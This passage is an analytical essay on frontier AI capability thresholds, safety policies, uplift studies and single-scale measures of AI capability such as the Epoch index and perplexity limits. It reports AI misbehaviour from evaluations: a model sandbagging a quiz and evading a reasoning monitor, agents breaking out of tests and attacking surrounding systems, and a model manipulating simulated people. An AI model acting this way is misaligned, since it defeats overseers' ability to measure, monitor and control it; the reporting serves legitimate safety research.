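Shevlane and colleagues ask whether a model can cause extreme harm and whether it would. They define extreme harm as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption to society, such as people and governments losing power on a wide scale. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm if somebody misused it or its own aims were bad. The developer then needs strong evidence that the model won't be misused in this way and won't act on bad aims. The worst cases probably require several abilities, but a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply one that the model lacks.

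### From a list to company policy

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they share the idea of capability thresholds. Three of the most important policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with its AI Act.

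| Policy | Weapons | Hacking | Manipulation | AI research | AI acting against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes, in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Yes | No | Yes | No separate category |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Merged with AI research |
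| EU code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control | Yes, as loss of control |

Thresholds can be worded quite specifically. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help someone who has, say, an undergraduate science degree. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace specialists so rare that the world has perhaps a few hundred of them. A team with millions of dollars could then use it to develop a weapon whose effects might match or exceed those of COVID-19.

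The EU code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It calls for developers to consider a model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU and California rules, extends some assessments to models that only OpenAI staff use, because those models might circumvent oversight.

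These thresholds are still much vaguer than the plutonium limits that Hernandez cited as an example to follow. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. It has also weakened its commitments about what happens when a model does. GovAI notes that the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

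### A cyber threshold in practice

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two ways for a model's cybersecurity capabilities to reach "Critical", the higher of the company's two levels. The model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

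OpenAI first gave Astra 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but in at least one case it used a different flaw that it had memorized in training. OpenAI therefore assembled a set of flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

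Experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain full control of a machine running the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

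The outside testers were less impressed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra meets the threshold depends largely on what "hardened" means, and two successes in OpenAI's laboratory are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI rated Astra Critical anyway, which seems right when there is doubt about a threshold meant to prevent disasters.

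The rating had real consequences:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.
- Eleven days later, it described a two-week pause in some training in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring the models' reasoning and actions was adding about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.
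- OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and released Astra two days later with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders.

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. It decided much of that response in the four weeks between the first warning and Astra's release. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

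### An attack on a signature scheme

Breaking cryptography is a clear example of an ability that could make an AI dangerous even if it were far from surpassing humans at everything. A digital signature proves that a message or software update came from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

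Halving a key's strength is worse than it sounds. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. For a key with 128 bits of strength, the number of steps falls from

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38} \quad \text{to} \quad 2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}.$$

At a trillion steps a second, the first attack would take about $10^{19}$ years and the second about seven months. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

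The model did not need to be good at politics or running factories to find this attack. Nobody had adopted HAWK yet, so the discovery prevented harm. If banks and governments had already been using it and a criminal had found the same attack, the damage could have been enormous.

Later findings were more sensitive. In a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but they announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but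 opposed slowing down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

None of the thresholds described above mentions breaking codes. OpenAI's cyber threshold might cover it if the model went on to attack a real system, but a mathematical weakness in a signature scheme isn't a flaw in anyone's software. Replacing "superintelligence" with a list has the disadvantage of leaving out abilities that nobody has thought of yet, which Bostrom's word covered. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that their list was incomplete.

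### Whether safety belongs to the model

The same attack on HAWK could prevent harm or cause it, depending on who found it and when. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that asking whether a model is safe is meaningful only if you specify who will use it, for what, and with what defences around it. They would put most protection outside the model and use tests mainly as early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

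Companies already accept part of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Anybody can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and hacking, while approved people and organisations can use Mythos, which blocks fewer. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends on context. It applies when a system is independent and devious enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe, and when people rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets. Without that access, the same model would not reach the threshold.

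Narayanan and Kapoor are right about *safety*, but a threshold is about what a model could contribute to a disaster. Someone could ask a homework assistant how to grow a virus, and knowing that the product is for schools does little to rule out that risk. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want developers to assess both the model and its uses. They leave out "structural" risks, which depend especially on politics and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them.

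The amount of protection the model itself must provide also depends on the danger. A bank can recover from a fraudulent email, and email filters improve as they are exposed to more fraud. Vaccines and other defences against an engineered epidemic may arrive only after many people have died.

### Exam scores and laboratory work

The thresholds for weapons concern how much a model helps a person, but developers mostly test the model's knowledge. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to decide whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, cautiously assuming that Astra could have answered correctly.

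| Test | Level OpenAI considered concerning | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed the third test only because of its refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having "High" ability in biology, and acknowledged that experiments with people in laboratories might change that conclusion. Similarly, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the worrying range on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model was manipulating simulated people.

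Controlled studies have measured how much access to a model helps. In an early one, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave 50 biologists and 50 students tasks connected with making a biological weapon. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

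More recent models made a much larger difference on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The advantage almost disappeared in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding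 against 55%, but the difference could have been due to chance. The team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that exam scores overstate how much models help in practice, at least for models from mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that AI didn't help, because with only nine successes it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The models were also more than a year older than Astra, so the trial doesn't show what a novice could do with Astra in late 2026.

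Tests could also miss an ability if the model hides it. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly trying to fail.

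### Who does the harm?

The weapons thresholds concern people who want to kill other people. This is closer to the dangers Pinker expected from particular tools than to Good's and Bostrom's worry about machines taking control. If a model could help thousands of people start epidemics, millions might die, but humans would still be making the decisions. Even a perfect test of how much a model helps novices would therefore provide little evidence about the risk of machines taking control.

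Shevlane and colleagues answer this with their second question, which is whether the model *would* use its abilities harmfully. They want developers to test whether a model pursues long-term goals, seeks power, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into working with other AI systems against people. Many abilities on their list would also be as useful to a model with harmful goals as to a criminal.

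The risk of AI hacking became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI then simulated a similar situation to see whether models would attack the surrounding computers instead of doing the task. It reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra wasn't involved in the original incident, but OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

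Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber tests, including an agent that broke out of a test to get a better score. Getting a better score is a far narrower goal than taking over the world, but the incident shows that hacking ability can do damage without a human attacker. The cyber thresholds therefore matter for misalignment as well as misuse.

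The thresholds for AI research are closest to the original worry, since Good's intelligence explosion starts with machines that design better machines. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI makes overall AI progress twice as fast. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could make AI harder for humans to control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google DeepMind now treats AI research and misalignment as one area of risk, and criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

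The models of September 2026 did not meet these standards. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, but OpenAI placed it below the High level for self-improvement. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers. Such judgments have become harder to make, however. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its research threshold had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

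### Where a general scale comes back

If dangerous abilities always rose together, one measure of general ability would predict them all, and listing them separately would achieve little. The policies already use such measures in places. Shevlane and colleagues focus on "frontier" models, which they define partly by average capability, and admit in a footnote that someone must choose which tests to include and how to weight them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to need the strictest rules if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and Grok 4's training took about 50 times that many.

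These uses of a scale are mostly harmless because they only decide which models developers should examine. They might miss a small model that was unusually good at designing viruses, but nobody concludes that a model is dangerous just because it needed a lot of computation.

Anthropic's threshold for faster research relies on a scale more heavily. To decide whether progress has doubled, it needs a measure of AI's "aggregate capabilities". As an example, it imagines that a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one:

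$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

This is the effective computation that Cotra used to forecast transformative AI, and it depends on the choice of tasks in the same way.

The dangerous abilities themselves don't always move together. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol many of the same tests:

| Ability | Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Software targets broken into | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Hacking | Irregular's real-world challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
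| Reverse engineering | Programs fully analysed within four attempts | 69% | 99% |
| Virus design | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (1 is perfect) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Virus design | Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (1 is perfect) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Protein design | Predicting the effects of mutations (1 is perfect) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Astra was a huge advance in hacking but only a slight one in biological design, so anyone who inferred its biological abilities from its hacking would have badly overestimated them. This comparison covers only two models and relies on imperfect tests, and nearly every ability has improved over several years. Still, it gives developers a good reason to keep testing each ability separately.

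Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons don't need a single scale, but they support the conclusion that more people could cause mass death, not that AI could take control. Manipulation thresholds have the same limitation when the concern is people running influence campaigns, as do cyber thresholds when the concern is criminals. When the concern is a model acting without permission, cyber thresholds partly answer the objection, because a model could use hacking to gain access that nobody gave it.

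Anthropic's test of whether AI could replace its researchers doesn't rely on a single scale, but its test of whether the pace of progress has doubled does. Neither test supports claims about an AI takeover without a further argument about what the resulting systems would be able and inclined to do. The thresholds for sabotage and loss of control answer the objection most directly, because they combine particular abilities with bad aims and access to something important. They are also the hardest to test, since a model that met them would have a reason to hide it.

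## Measuring general capability with one number after all

Anthropic needs a single measure of its models' overall capability to tell whether AI progress has doubled. Most people who restated the danger of AI tried to avoid such a measure, but other writers defended it as a rough summary that happens to work. If they are right, the single-scale objection is much weaker, because "far smarter than humans" could be meaningful in the same loose way as "far stronger than humans".

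### A concept as rough as strength

In 2023, Scott Alexander compared intelligence to physical strength. He was answering critics who accused people worried about AI of Platonism, meaning that they treated intelligence as a perfect essence separate from the things minds do. Alexander thought their argument didn't require such an essence. Physical strength isn't one thing either, but people who do well on one test of strength tend to do well on others, so "stronger" is a useful word. Intelligence is similar. Scores on the math and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match.

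He also appealed to the history of AI. For decades, researchers built expert knowledge into their programs by hand, and simple general methods kept overtaking those programs as computers got faster. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this "the bitter lesson". Language models improved at both law and chemistry because companies trained bigger networks on more text, not because they wrote a separate component for each subject.

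One reply to Alexander described a "football quotient", which adds up a player's scores for dribbling, shooting and other skills. It would predict fairly well who is good at football, and perhaps at basketball too, though two players with the same total might be good at different things. If the test had a written part and a physical part, the two scores would probably correlate among people, because people who know the rules often play the game. But GPT-4 would do superbly on the written part and couldn't attempt the physical part, while a trained monkey would do the reverse.

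On this view, people have a general factor largely because they share a design. Nearly everyone has working vision, a long-term memory and control of their limbs, but an AI system can lack any of these. It is therefore pointless to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car, although "intelligence" is still a useful word for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4.

A commenter answered that the shared material matters more than the shared design. Every part of a person's brain uses much the same kind of neuron, so someone with better neurons will be better at many things, and computing power and data might likewise make an AI better at many things. The commenter thought the football argument would have been sensible five years earlier, when adding an ability usually meant adding a component.

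Much of this dispute is about which machines to compare. There is surely no general factor across calculators, cars and chatbots. There may be one across large models that companies train in similar ways, and those are the machines Alexander was worried about. But people aren't part of that group, so a scale that ranks such models won't necessarily apply to us.

### Constantin's question and Pinker's cars

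Sarah Constantin challenged Pinker over the general factor, using human test scores to defend a single scale of intelligence. As Aaronson relays her argument, the factor accounts for a large share of the differences between people on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. Constantin asked whether it was so unreasonable to think that the factor measures something that would still make sense well above the highest human score, even if not all the way to infinity.

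Pinker replied that a single number for general capability is like a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better suspension and sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant only enormous IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could recall strings of digits far better than any person. He thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 or of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

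He also argued that intelligence is "one-dimensional" only in the sense that a statistician can always extract a single principal component from a set of correlated scores. That is always possible, but the component may explain nearly all of the variation in the scores or very little of it.

### How much one factor explains

To look for a common component among AI systems, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test). They rescale the columns so that each has the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The weights are calculated from the data, so nobody has to decide in advance how much mathematics matters compared with translation.

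Suppose there are $k$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, which is zero or more. The first component then accounts for

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of all the variation in the table. With ten tests that have nothing to do with each other, a researcher can still extract a component, but it explains only 10%. If $r$ is 0.3, it explains 37%, and if $r$ is 0.8, it explains 82%. Pinker is right that finding a component proves nothing. Its size is the interesting part. (Factor analysis, a close relative, first separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each.)

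In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation. Language models look even more one-dimensional. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component explained about 80% and the first three about 97%. However, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), which covered 29 models and 27 tasks, found that three factors fitted better than one, and identified them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

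More recent work has had similar results. In 2025, Epoch AI found one dominant component and a weaker one, which it called "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to be good at working as agents but worse at vision and difficult mathematics. Nguyen and Fithian's single ability number for each model fits the same pattern, though only for software tasks.

These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the table. A sample that includes both tiny and huge models will show strong correlations, because the huge ones score higher on nearly every test. Among a few leading models from the same month, the order may change from test to test. Leaderboards also contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models, so 1,232 entries are much less evidence than they seem.

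### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers rarely have a complete table, because old models never took the new tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI's index deals with this by borrowing item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces the method to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues, and describes how it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model $m$ gets an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

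$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

and a computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores available.

If two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3, a model with ability 1 should score 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model with ability 3 should score 95% and 50%. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if each shares a test with a third model. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These look like IQ scores but aren't based on the human average.

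According to Epoch AI, leading models improve each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

Claims about the speed of progress depend on the index's scale, not just on how it ranks models. If a model's score goes from 10 to 20 to 40, its progress seems to accelerate, but the logarithms of those scores are evenly spaced. A different formula for the curve could stretch or squeeze the index in the same way without changing how the models rank. Epoch AI's formula is a standard choice, and growth in METR's horizons also sped up in 2024, so the acceleration is probably not just a result of the scale chosen.

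The method also assumes, without testing, that each model has a single level of ability. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at vision gets a score in between that describes neither skill.

### Choosing the weights in advance

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took the other route. His formula with Marcus Hutter adds up an agent's success in every computable environment, using weights fixed beforehand. The weight of an environment $\mu$ is

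$$w_\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. This is a way of applying Occam's razor, since it treats simple worlds as more likely.

The measure is less free of human preferences than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the programming language someone chooses. In some parts of mathematics that choice makes little difference, since changing the language shifts the answer by at most a constant, but here it matters enormously. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter himself, showed that a perverse choice of language can put almost any agent near the top of the scale, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Nobody can calculate it exactly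 either, because no program can find $K(\mu)$ for every environment.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses a leading theory of human test scores to divide this standard into ten abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

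The equal weights are a convention, and it is debatable whether hearing should count as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that a system could score 90% while being unable to form lasting memories, which would make it useless for many jobs. Using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average would give that system a score of zero.

At 100%, however, the weights don't matter, because a system gets full marks only by matching the adult at every ability on the list. Extra skill at mathematics can't make up for missing memory, since each ability earns at most 10%. This is a form of dominance, and people can dispute the list item by item. The definition therefore uses a single scale only to measure how far a system falls short. Pinker could still object that a theory of differences between people is a strange source for a list of what machines need.

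### One model, three tests

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in late 2026, shows how one system can score on different tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives its results on Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives its ARC-AGI-3 result. The earlier scores come from the papers that introduced the tests, by Phan and colleagues (2025), Mazeika and colleagues (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation (2026).

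| Test | What counts as success | Best model at launch | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answering specialist questions from many subjects | 8% | 74.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Doing a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional | 2.5% | 41.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar interactive puzzles | Under 1% | 79% |

The percentages aren't comparable with each other, but each can be compared with human performance. The model is far ahead of any individual on Humanity's Last Exam, where hardly anyone could answer more than a small part because no one specializes in so many subjects. It is behind people on the other two tests. It fails to match a paid professional on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and people could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3.

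A model's score also depends on the test set-up. In ARC Prize's results, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Fable 5.2 ranks above Astra only if the standard figure is used.

Yet scores on all three tests rose enormously in less than two years, as Alexander would have expected. Models can share a strong common factor and still have an uneven profile compared with people, because factor analysis uses only differences *between models*. If every model fails a test completely, their scores are identical, so the test correlates with nothing and the analysis has to exclude it. Even if a general factor explained 100% of the variation between models, there could therefore still be many things that none of them can do.

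The index therefore also has no single point for human level. Human level would be well below Fable 5.2 if measured by an exam of specialist knowledge, but above it if measured by a set of freelance projects.

### A speed limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress with something simpler than a collection of tests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks most modern AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from one process, training a network to predict a huge body of text, even though from a distance they look like a set of techniques for particular abilities. His argument is close to Alexander's, but it adds a unit of measurement.

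A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and raising $e$ to that power gives the perplexity. A lower number means better prediction. At a log-perplexity of 0.70, the perplexity is about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Good prediction also makes text easier to compress, since a computer can store likely tokens in fewer bits, and researchers often treat the two as the same skill.

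OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's figure of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than fourteen months at the new one.

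Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's hope that perplexity "could give us a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

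A week later, OpenAI's leaders went further in describing AI capability on a single scale. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

Perplexity has an advantage over computation, the scale Cotra used in her 2020 forecast, because it also reflects better algorithms. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A limit on computation might have allowed all of them.

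But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value on the scale. A regulator who set a limit at 0.70 would be guessing which abilities appear beyond it.

Comparing companies also takes care, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models predict the same page, but one company's software splits it into 100 tokens and the other's into 130. If the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, the second has 0.54, since the same total uncertainty is spread over more tokens. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference is easy, and they seem to be right.

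### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the same kind of data for Claude. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when it has finished learning to predict text. But companies then put the model through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code, and perplexity leaves that stage out. Faisal gives the OpenAI figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

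| Model | Log-perplexity | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan thinks perplexity tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

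*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the number got worse while the model stayed just as capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Developers now have every reason to lower perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to raise the number they report, and perplexity might then no longer track ability as it has in the past.

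He still worries that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour people don't want. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would miss. He took 19 models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's Epoch score quite accurately from its perplexity and release date ($R^2 = 0.90$). At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best public models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks the slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer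 improve their models' predictions would put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan's argument also relies on a single scale, since he can call o3 more capable than GPT-4.5 only because the index ranks it higher. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and o3 answered 49%. Someone who cared mostly about knowledge could reverse his ranking. His ranking is still reasonable for judging danger, since o3 was much better at long problems in mathematics and programming, but it depends on a judgment about which abilities matter.

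Kaplan's own proposal adds three measures to perplexity: an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two measure a particular ability and a particular effect, so his system partly returns to the restatements that the single number was meant to replace.

### Correlation, extrapolation and cause

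Defenders of a general factor for AI may mean only that scores on different tests rise and fall together today. The evidence for this is strong for large language models on the usual tests. Even perplexity fits the pattern, since Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured it on code, web pages or other text. The correlations are weaker for particular dangerous abilities. For example, Astra was far better than its predecessor at hacking but hardly better at designing viruses.

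An argument about superintelligence depends on the claim that scores will keep rising together above human level, which is much less certain. Charles Spearman, who discovered the human general factor, reported in 1927 that tests correlated less strongly among more able people, though later researchers have disagreed about the size of the effect. Something similar could happen to AI if companies train hardest on tasks that a computer can grade. By late 2026, general-purpose models had surpassed people in mathematics but still failed most freelance projects. They had improved very quickly at those projects, however, so the gap may be temporary.

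Defenders may also mean that one underlying thing *causes* the scores to rise together. Researchers who study people mostly have to infer causes from correlations, but AI developers can run experiments. When they train a larger network on more data, it usually improves at many tasks, which is good evidence for a common cause. But the rise from GPT-4o's 127 to o3's 149, with almost no change in perplexity, suggests that reinforcement learning is a separate cause. The index combines the effects of both and causes nothing itself, much like Pinker's rating for cars.

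That doesn't save Pinker's conclusion, because he expected each ability to need its own technology. Developers have found a few methods that improve many abilities, and anyone worried about AI can point to those methods directly. But an argument that these methods will take machines past people in persuasion, strategy and whatever else a takeover requires still assumes that abilities will keep rising together. It therefore brings back the single scale of general capability, this time openly and with some evidence.

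## Writers who kept the word superintelligence

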